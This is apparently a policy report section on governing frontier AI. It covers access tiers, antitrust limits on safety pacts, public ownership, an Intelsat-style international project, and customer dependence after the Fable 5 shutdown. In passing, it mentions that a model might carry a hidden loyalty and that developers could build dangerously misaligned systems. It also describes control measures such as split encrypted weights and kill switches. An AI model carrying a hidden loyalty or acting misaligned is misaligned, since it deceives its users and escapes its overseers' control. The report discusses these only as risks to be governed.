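A regulator could also decide who may use a released model, a choice that developers and the White House made between them in 2026. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Anyone could use systems for learning without identifying themselves. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger systems. Only vetted organizations could use frontier systems, with a record of what they did. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would set and publish the criteria.

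The body would assess each system's capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and assign it to the highest tier that any of these indicated. This would answer much of the objection to Glasswing, since a water company left off the list could at least read the rules and argue that it met them.

But the criteria look too strict for today's products. Toh and Jain would push a system towards the top tier if it works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world, even when its other abilities are modest. Ordinary commercial agents already do this, so a small business could lose tools it now buys with a credit card. The tiers also do little about internal use, because they sort a model's outside users and an internal model has none. Toh and Jain leave that case to a separate ceiling, above which nobody should build or use a system.

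### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with 55 senators by WilmerHale's count. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least five Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each house, which Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) describes as out of reach. The administration has opposed binding safety rules, and MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes Trump as "100% in favor of Super Intelligence".

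The Sanders–Casar ban therefore has little chance of becoming law before 2029, although several Democrats want a vote on a pause and a ban as soon as the session opens. The FRONTIER Act has better prospects, with a Republican author and 11 co-sponsors from both parties. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists it and the Kill Switch Act among the proposals that bipartisan support could help pass the Senate, but gives better odds to bills on children's safety and chip exports. In an October survey, 66 percent of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. A serious incident could change Republican minds quickly.

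Congress is now less likely to override state laws, so California, New York and Illinois will probably set the minimum requirements for American developers through 2028. Congressional committees can also act without passing a law. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. From January they will be able to use subpoenas to ask about unreleased models.

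## Competition rules, public ownership and a single public project

Tests and stop orders leave a near-AGI system in its developer's hands. Other remedies would change who owns such systems or who has a right to use them. Courts could make a developer share its system, a public fund could take half of the company, or governments could build their own systems. So far, existing US antitrust law has probably done more to discourage AI developers from cooperating on safety than to limit any one developer's power.

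### Mergers and the duty to share

Merger control lets authorities block a company from buying its competitors or suppliers, for example if a leading developer tried to buy its closest rival or a major chipmaker. But it does not apply when a company gets ahead by training a better model, as Anthropic did in April 2026. It also cannot create new competitors. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites an estimate that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon would spend $610 billion on capital projects in 2026, and notes that even Apple chose to use Google's model instead of building its own.

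American law allows a company to keep a monopoly it earned with a better product, but it can sometimes require a monopolist to deal with its rivals. Hovenkamp (2022), in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, explains that plaintiffs seek this remedy when a monopolist refuses to sell rivals access to an essential facility, meaning something it controls and they need. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains, which had stopped offering a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth.

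The Court took a narrower view in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). It held that Verizon did not break antitrust law by giving rivals poor service on its telephone network, partly because regulators already oversaw their access to it. It also warned that forced sharing could discourage investment. Kanter (2026), in *Antitrust for the AI Era*, points out that the duty to deal with rivals survived, since an appeals court in 2020 rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended it. Abrams (2025), in *Clarifying Trinko as Precedent in EHR and AI-Memory Duty to Deal Cases*, thinks courts cite the case too often but that it fits disputes where regulators already govern access. A law that set up access tiers for AI models could therefore make antitrust suits over access harder to win.

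A company that Anthropic had left out of Project Glasswing would have had a weak case. It would have needed to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power, but OpenAI was selling a comparable model within weeks, long before a trial could have started. The duty to deal protects only competitors, so a hospital or water company could not have relied on it. A small security firm that competes with Anthropic's own scanning product would have had a better claim, but Anthropic could have answered that it had a genuine safety reason for refusing.

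### Equal access and regulated prices

Utility rules require a supplier to serve similar customers on similar terms, and sometimes limit its prices, without anyone having to win a lawsuit first. *AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes equal-access rules for companies that provide AI models. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* explains why software companies might want them. Application developers paid over $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as the year before, and most depend on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. All three also sell their own applications, so they have a reason to give these developers slower or worse service.

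Regulators could detect this without seeing a model's weights. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) suggests sending similar requests repeatedly and comparing how the provider treats them. An auditor would flag a gap of more than 15 percent in refusals or in the slowest response times if it lasted for seven days and the provider had no documented, objective reason for it. For example, if the slowest 5 percent of requests took more than 10 seconds for the provider's own product and more than 12 seconds for a competitor's, the provider would need to explain that 20 percent gap if it lasted for seven days.

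The exception for objective reasons would let a developer keep vetting users, provided it wrote down its criteria and applied them to everyone. A restriction that also protects the developer's business, such as Anthropic's block on using Fable for frontier AI research, would be harder to justify. An equal-access rule could require Anthropic to show that the block improves safety. But the rule would not affect a model that the developer uses only internally.

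Price limits fit AI less well. A utility regulator usually works out a company's costs and allows a fair return on equipment that lasts for decades. Frontier developers replace their models so often that a regulator could easily finish its calculations too late. Competition was already lowering prices in the autumn of 2026. Price limits would make more sense if one developer were the only one at the frontier for years.

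### What happened when Bell had to share

The best evidence on forced sharing comes from the Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T that ran most of America's telephone service. Its manufacturer, Western Electric, made over 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment, and its research company, Bell Labs, invented the transistor. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three companies. The Defense Department lobbied against a breakup because it considered Bell vital to national defense. The 1956 settlement, a consent decree, kept Bell whole but required it to license all its existing patents for free and stay out of other industries.

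*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of the decree, which opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents. The researchers counted how often other companies' later patents cited them, and compared this with citations to similar patents that Bell did not own. Citations rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000, over the first five years. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 percent among large, old companies.

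None of this gain was in telecommunications, the industry the government had sued over. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made, so a competitor could use Bell's patents for free and still have almost no one to sell to. The free licenses spread Bell's technology to new industries but did not weaken its control of telecommunications. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, also found a lasting rise in innovation only outside telecommunications.

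### Why a dangerous model is different

Patents are public, so engineers could already read how Bell's inventions worked, and the decree only took away Bell's right to charge for them or sue. But a frontier developer's weights are secret, and once the developer had given them to a licensee, no court could recover every copy.

The companies that gained most from Bell's patents were small and new, and such companies are the hardest to vet. Sharing a developer's weights with only a few large, secure companies would reduce the danger but also lose much of the benefit seen in the Bell case. Recipients would also need enough chips to run the model, and a few companies control most of those.

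Forced sharing could also reduce investment. Bell was a regulated monopoly with a controlled rate of return, which probably explains why its own research fell only a little. An AI developer has no such protection and may have only a few months to earn back the cost of a model before a rival matches it. Goldstein and Salib (2026, *Minnesota Law Review Headnotes*) argue that some market power may be good for AI because the prospect of monopoly profits encourages innovation.

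A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests requiring the leading developer to sell other AGI developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. By the earlier estimate, buyers would then be at most about 11 months behind. Rivals usually catch up faster than that already, so the rule would matter if recursive self-improvement let one company pull away. However, each buyer would be another place from which someone could steal the weights.

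### When safety agreements look like cartels

Antitrust law also limits what rivals can agree to do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the reason for them. They normally treat an agreement among competitors to limit output this way. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause in AI development could be treated the same way.

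Safety may not be a defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, which fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company that wrongly counted on leniency could face years of lawsuits and have to pay three times the damage it caused.

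The legal risk grows as a pause becomes more credible. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little to sue over, but no company can rely on the others to stop. A contract with inspections and penalties would let them trust one another more, but it would be evidence of an agreement to restrict output. Felstead thinks a scheme would be easier to defend if each company contracted separately with the same auditor, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

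Regulators have reason to be suspicious of an agreement among AI developers to slow down. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, compares a joint AI slowdown to this case and reports that competition lawyers disagree about whether it would be legal. The carmakers had agreed to hold back a technology that would have protected the public. The AI developers say they want to hold back a dangerous one, and a court would have to decide whether to believe them.

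In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that by September 21 paying subscribers had sued the four companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. The companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called this request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

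Much smaller forms of cooperation are also legally uncertain. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation but were unsure how much the law allowed. Just Security notes that federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. Singh argues in ProMarket that even Glasswing may have broken the law, because large companies shared security information and got a tool that their smaller competitors could not. This claim looks weaker than the one against a pause, because Anthropic seems to have chosen the members itself, and a company acting alone has much more freedom to choose its customers than a group does. Singh suggests that Anthropic ask the Justice Department to review the project. The department did such reviews quickly for medical suppliers during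 the COVID-19 pandemic.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a specific exemption in July. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay training or release. Before a joint delay, they would have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

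The bill has two weaknesses. First, companies would need only to notify the department, not get its approval, and the notices would be secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn why a product was late. Second, the bill states that the exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing or dividing up markets, but it does not state the same for agreements to delay. The requirement to act almost entirely for security probably rules out price-fixing and market division through those agreements, but Congress could easily make that explicit.

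Felstead prefers a law that orders developers to stop when their models cross set thresholds, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. This is a good argument for binding rules like those Amodei proposed in November, rather than a private agreement among the same companies.

### A public half-share

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill to make the public a part-owner of the large AI companies. According to his summary, companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their equity, in shares. A company would owe the tax 90 days after the law passed, or within 90 days of reaching the threshold.

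A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list Congress supplied, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also wanted equal representation on each company's board. Board seats could matter more than the commission's votes, because shareholders rarely vote on whether to train or release a model.

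Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should own part of the result. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public ownership as a way to give people a say in how a few companies change work and public debate. They also show that the idea has precedent. The Trump administration has made deals for shares in more than two dozen companies, including 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. The Intel stake is now worth five times what the government paid.

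The main objection is that the bill would combine corporate and state power. *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* (Leddy) quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who argues that the government cannot be neutral when it regulates, taxes, investigates and buys from companies it partly owns. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) adds that officials would have a reason never to let these companies fail. Anthropic would have found it much harder to defy the Pentagon if government appointees had held half the seats on its board.

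The bill could also affect competition in ways its sponsor may not want. Companies would have to separate their AI businesses from everything else within 90 days, and a non-AI company could no longer own an AI company. Google could no longer pay for training with advertising revenue, which has helped it keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission would own half of every large developer, so it could press all of them to slow down without any agreement among rivals, but it would gain little financially from competition between them. As under California's law, a laboratory that sold nothing would stay below the revenue threshold.

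Sanders's bill would give the public a share of AI profits and give officials some control over the companies, but Congress could separate these aims. A fund with non-voting shares could share the profits without giving officials control, though the developer would still decide who gets access to its systems. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund, tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Its chances will not be much better in the next Congress.

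### Nationalization and joint projects

Nationalization goes further than a half-share, because the state would own the developer outright and control its weights. Officials would then know about models the company used only internally. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and give Congress options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. It would not nationalize anything itself. Nationalization would make a takeover by a sitting leader easier, because one government would control both the army and the most capable AI.

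A joint project would divide that control among several countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies that would carry out the largest training runs at highly secure sites. It would begin with a pilot, grow if that went well, and later absorb the remaining private projects. Countries would join to get access to advanced chips. Belfield argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving development to technology companies or a single state, but concedes that the case would be much weaker if developers no longer needed enormous, concentrated computing power.

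Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, is the most developed historical model for such a project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US government could have built the network alone but chose an international project, partly to compete with the Soviet Union for influence in developing countries and partly to prevent an AT&T monopoly. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to lead the work, and in 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

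Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design:

| Feature | Intelsat in 1964 | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | US, European countries, Canada, Japan, Australia | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea |
| US share of votes | 60.1%, and never below 50.5% | 52% |
| Major decisions | US votes plus 12.5% from other members | Two thirds of votes and two thirds of founders |
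| Who does the technical work | Private contractors | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Competing projects | Members could not set up regional systems | Members ban frontier training elsewhere |

The United States would make most decisions alone, but it would need its allies' support to deploy a model, publish its weights or change the values it was trained to follow. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the model. All of them could also use kill switches in the project's data centers. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking the finished system for itself, which voting rules alone could not do.

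The comparison with Intelsat is more encouraging about cooperation than about control. Satellites needed ground stations abroad, so the United States needed other countries' consent. It needs allies for AI too, especially for chipmaking equipment, but three American companies already have near-AGI systems. Control of AGI would also be worth far more than control of telephone calls, so members would be more tempted to break the agreement. Intelsat's members renegotiated their agreement within a decade and capped the American vote at 40 percent. A government that expected a similar change might refuse to join. Forethought describes the proposal as work in progress.

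In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom offers an alternative with less government control, in which a publicly traded company would build AGI and people and governments around the world would buy its shares. This would spread the profits more widely, but some classes of shares could carry ten times as many votes as others, so wide ownership would not guarantee shared control.

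### One project or several

Supporters of a single project argue that it would end the race between developers, and the evidence for such a race is good. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that leading developers saw a growing need to slow down but that none could risk doing so alone. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, no laboratory paused. More projects also mean more chances that somebody builds a dangerously misaligned system, although this matters less if all the developers use similar methods.

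A merger is much less certain to stop the race. Forethought's 2024 analysis points out that China might respond by combining its own projects and speeding up. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. Both predictions are plausible, but neither has been tested. Regulation could slow several developers at once without a merger. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies examine one another's products and want to look responsible.

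The second argument for one project is that it would be easier to secure, because there would be fewer systems to defend and the state could provide its best protection. Belfield cites a 2024 RAND analysis in which no AI company met even the third of five security levels. That weakness doesn't show that a merged project would have strong security. A single project would be a more valuable target, and if it were large it might have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller ones. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview included a contractor's worker, and a public project would have contractors too. A government could also require several companies to meet the same high standard.

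The case for several projects is that they give users a choice and limit one another's power. The claim about choice has the best evidence of any premise in this debate. OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices in the autumn when they were competing closely, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale when the government's order took Fable 5 offline. There is less evidence that developers would expose a rival's serious misconduct, such as a hidden loyalty in its model. They would have the skill and a motive, but they would also need access to the rival's systems.

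Some people argue that the debate is pointless because rising costs will leave only one project anyway. Forethought replies that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could split the revenue and both profit. The leading developer has also changed often since 2023, and there is no sign yet of a single winner.

Forethought concluded in 2024 that a single Western project would probably be bad overall, because the danger from concentrated power outweighed uncertain gains in safety. It had little confidence in this view and noted that it put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others do. Someone with a much higher estimate could reasonably accept more concentration in exchange for a slower race. By contrast, the 2026 proposal tentatively favors an international project, partly because a coalition of democracies would restrain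 the United States.

On present evidence, several developers under common safety rules seem better than a single merged project, because the benefits of competition can already be seen, while those of a merger are mostly predicted. That could change if one company began to pull far ahead, because the choice would then be between a private monopoly and a public one. Forethought also describes intermediate arrangements. For example, a public project could train and test the base models and then let several companies adapt and sell them, or separate developers could need a common body's approval before training a much more capable system.

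## When many users depend on one system

Having several competing developers protects customers only if they can switch between them when they need to. When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, rival models were on sale, and the shutdown was apparently more of a nuisance than a disaster for most of Anthropic's customers. But they had used the model for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Suddenly losing a system could be much more disruptive if people had spent years building it into their work.

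### Four kinds of dependence

People use the word "dependence" for several problems that need different remedies. A hospital might lose access to its AI system for an afternoon, or find that leaving its supplier costs too much. It might make the same wrong diagnosis as every other hospital that uses the system, or find that none of its doctors can still read a scan without it.

| Kind of dependence | Test |
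|---|---|
| Interruption of service | What stops within a day if the system goes offline? |
| Lock-in | How much money and time would it take to switch to another supplier? |
| Shared errors | When this system is wrong, how often are other systems or users wrong at the same time? |
| Loss of skill | Who could still do the work without the system, and how well? |

Lock-in can persist even when a rival is cheaper. Suppose a company pays $20,000 a month for a model and a rival's would do the same work for $15,000. If rewriting instructions, retesting the results and retraining staff cost $30,000, the company would need six months to recover that cost. The leading developer has changed about once every four months since 2023, so a better offer may appear before then, and the company might reasonably stay with its current model.

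Skills fade slowly, and a company may not notice the loss until the system fails. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients. After they had become used to the AI, the rate was 22.4 percent among patients they examined without it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Still, it suggests that even experienced specialists can lose some skill within months.

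### What customers lost on June 12

The shutdown of June 12 to July 1 is close to a natural experiment, because an export order removed one system regardless of how well customers had prepared. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, so customers had almost no warning.

Many programmers lost very little when GitHub suspended Fable 5 in Copilot, its coding assistant, on the same day. Copilot users could still choose other Claude models, including Opus 4.8 (GitHub, 2026).

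Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose software drafts documents for lawyers, said it had lost far more. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company sued the government and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion called Fable 5 "integral" to its platform and said it had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

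These are a plaintiff's claims, and it is hard to see how a company could depend on a three-day-old model to survive. Legion also argued that it could never regain the ground it lost to competitors during a suspension. But every competitor that used Fable lost access on the same day, so Legion fell behind only those that had built on another developer's model.

Security teams had a stronger complaint. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that the halt gave defenders less time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. The loss was uneven. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept the older Mythos Preview, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency,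 which Anthropic had invited to join Project Glasswing, learned that it would not get access. The order was meant to improve security, but it also interrupted an independent safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, which lost both new models while testing them.

The immediate damage to businesses was probably small, according to Forrester's *Total Recall*, because most had not yet built Fable into their products. Forrester, a technology research and advisory firm, warned that the next suspension might come later in a model's life, when a customer could have hundreds of automated tasks that call the model by name.

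### Who switched, and how well it worked

The best public figures on switching come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) compared OpenRouter's weekly traffic before and during the shutdown. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable's release to 17.6 percent two weeks later. Over the same period, the share held by the Chinese developer Z.ai's GLM models rose from nothing to 6.7 percent. According to the analysis, GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

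The volumes only weakly support that conclusion. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by only about 0.3 trillion tokens, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion, while GLM's rose by about 2.1 trillion. Most of GLM's gain must therefore have come from other developers' customers or from new work, unless Anthropic was replacing lost customers almost as fast as they left. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the shutdown, and a cheap new model would have attracted users anyway. Anthropic's traffic in late June was still higher than in the week before Fable came out, so many Fable users probably went back to an older Claude model.

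OpenRouter's customers can also switch unusually easily, because they don't need to sign a new contract to use another company's model. A bank that had spent months approving one supplier would have switched more slowly.

Evidence on how well the substitutes worked is mostly anecdotal. *Quantitative Analysis* collects comments from developers, one of whom finished two small projects with GLM-5.2 over a weekend for $20 and noticed nothing wrong. Others complained that the model kept questioning and repeating its own reasoning. Its price per token was a tenth of Fable's, but the savings were smaller than that suggests because it used about 42,000 tokens on a task for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 needed 16,000.

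When Fable returned, it was a somewhat different product. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a new safeguard blocked the technique behind the order in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer for it than direct customers. Some users found the model more restricted, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and others objected to new limits on how much use their subscriptions covered. A customer who had tested Fable thoroughly in June would have needed to test it again in July.

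The shutdown did little lasting damage to Anthropic's business. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that the company's revenue growth dipped in June, largely because of the government's action, and then recovered. After Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5 in late July, businesses soon spent more on it than on Fable. Customers could evidently switch away from Fable, but they may still have been locked in to Anthropic, which sells both models.

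### The arithmetic of failing together

A second system can protect users against interruptions, but it helps less if it tends to fail at the same time as the first. This tendency, called correlated failure, arises when systems share a model, a supplier or a flaw.

Suppose two systems each fail with probability *p*. Their correlation, *ρ*, is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the systems always fail at the same time. The probability that both are down is then:

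*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two systems each fail 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.01), or about 53 minutes a year. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both are down 0.505 percent of the time (0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0099), or about 44 hours a year, which is some fifty times as long.

The chance that the backup is down when the main system fails is the more useful number for someone who needs the backup. It is 1 percent if the failures are independent and 50.5 percent if their correlation is 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.01 roughly doubles the time that both systems are down, because independent failures would rarely coincide.

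Rival companies' AI systems can fail together when they depend on the same supplier. On November 18, 2025, a configuration file at Cloudflare grew too large and crashed software that handles traffic for a large share of the web. Many users lost access to both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours, so subscribing to one as a backup for the other did not protect them.

### How often models make the same mistake

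A system can also fail by giving a wrong answer while appearing to work normally. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, against about 13 percent by chance.

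If a company checks one model's answers against a second model's, it will miss errors when both models give the same wrong answer. If that happened in 60 percent of the cases in which both models were wrong, the comparison would reveal only the other 40 percent.

Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A second opinion from another model may therefore become less independent as models improve. Errors in the tests' official answers could explain some of this pattern, because two good models that give the same correct answer would both be marked wrong.

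Later studies found similar overlap in other kinds of work:

- **Forecasting:** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.
- **Law:** *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, although at least one model knew the answer to 98.4 percent.
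- **Science:** *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave 46 difficult questions to GPT-4.1 and several Claude models. All four models got six of them wrong. The sample is too small to settle much, but the models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared.

None of these figures can be used in the formula for outages. The 60 percent match rate measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and the forecasting correlation also reflects the size of the errors. But all the studies suggest that agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts would be. Several tested models that are now old, so the overlap between the newest models could be higher or lower.

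### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Economists and computer scientists call it an algorithmic monoculture when many organizations rely on the same algorithm for decisions. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if only a single crop is planted. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can leave everyone worse off, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaced and nothing unexpected goes wrong.

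In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human reviewer or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly general assumptions about errors, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the reviewers and gives each firm a better hire on average than its own reviewer would, whichever method the other firm uses. Yet when both firms use it, both hire worse people on average than if both had used their own reviewers.

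A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three applicants, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A human reviewer ranks the best applicant first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. For both, a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of applicants it puts in the wrong order. The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

| This firm's method | Other firm uses its own reviewer | Other firm uses the algorithm |
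|---|---|---|
| Own reviewer | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

In both columns, the firm gains by using the algorithm. But if both firms use it, each gets 61.8, less than the 62.1 each would get if both kept their reviewers. The second firm to choose may spot a good applicant the first overlooked if the firms have separate reviewers, but it repeats the first firm's mistake if they share a ranking.

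The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears once the algorithm ranks the best applicant first about 61 percent of the time. The theorem shows that a better tool can cause collective harm, but not that it usually does. A tool that is much better than people will normally more than make up for the lost variety.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether some applicants might be rejected everywhere. They simulated up to 20 firms with the same job description, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, the share was about 20 percent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so perfect rankings would have excluded them too. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg, who argued that monoculture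 can help applicants on average, because those who get offers have more of them to choose from.

### Backups that fail with the original

Buying from two suppliers does not help if both sell the same model under different names. A company that used one firm's coding assistant and another firm's security scanner, without knowing that both ran on Fable, would have lost both on June 12. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their systems for indirect connections to the suspended models, including alternative names and automatic routing rules. Forrester suggests asking every software supplier which models its products use and whether it has tested a replacement. Customers cannot easily verify the answers, but a supplier that cannot answer is probably unprepared.

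Different models can also reach customers through the same service, so one fault can cut off both a model and its replacement. On June 17, five days after GitHub suspended Fable, a faulty configuration change made most of Copilot's leading models unavailable for over an hour, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026). A programmer who had replaced Fable with another leading model in Copilot could easily have lost that model too.

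A month later, the same arrangement worked well when a fault at an outside supplier disrupted Fable 5 in Copilot for four and a half hours. At the worst point, about 31 percent of requests failed. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) notes that users could avoid the problem by choosing another model. Offering many models therefore protects a service's users when one model fails, but not when the whole service fails.

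A backup that nobody has tested may not work either. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so a replacement might format its answers in a way that breaks the customer's software, or refuse requests that the original accepted. Gartner, another research firm, advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to an older model, but to decide which substitute was acceptable for each task and pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality. The backup also needs spare capacity, because if thousands of companies have chosen the same second supplier, they will all turn to it on the same day.

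### Contracts, portability and drills

A customer can write exit terms into its contract before it depends on a supplier. Useful terms include advance notice before the supplier retires or changes a model, a transition period in which the old service keeps running, the return of the customer's data, and a refund if the service stops. These terms work well when a supplier raises its prices or drops a product. They would have helped less in June, because a contract can settle who pays for an interruption but cannot require a developer to keep a model running when the law forbids it. Legion, which said it had a contractual right to Fable, still lost access.

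Portability, the ability to move work to another supplier, depends more on how the customer builds its software. Forrester recommends adding a layer of software that can send the same request to different companies' models, and keeping a list of every process that relies on a particular model. The customer should also store its instructions, past results and test cases outside the supplier's system. A customer that switches still cannot take everything with it. For example, if a developer has retrained a closed model on the customer's data, the developer normally keeps the new weights.

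Forrester also warns American companies against simply replacing an American supplier with a European or Chinese one, since another government could restrict that model too. It still suggests considering foreign models as backups, along with models a company can run on its own machines. An open-weight model on the customer's own computers is the only backup that no developer can switch off, though it will usually be months behind the best closed models.

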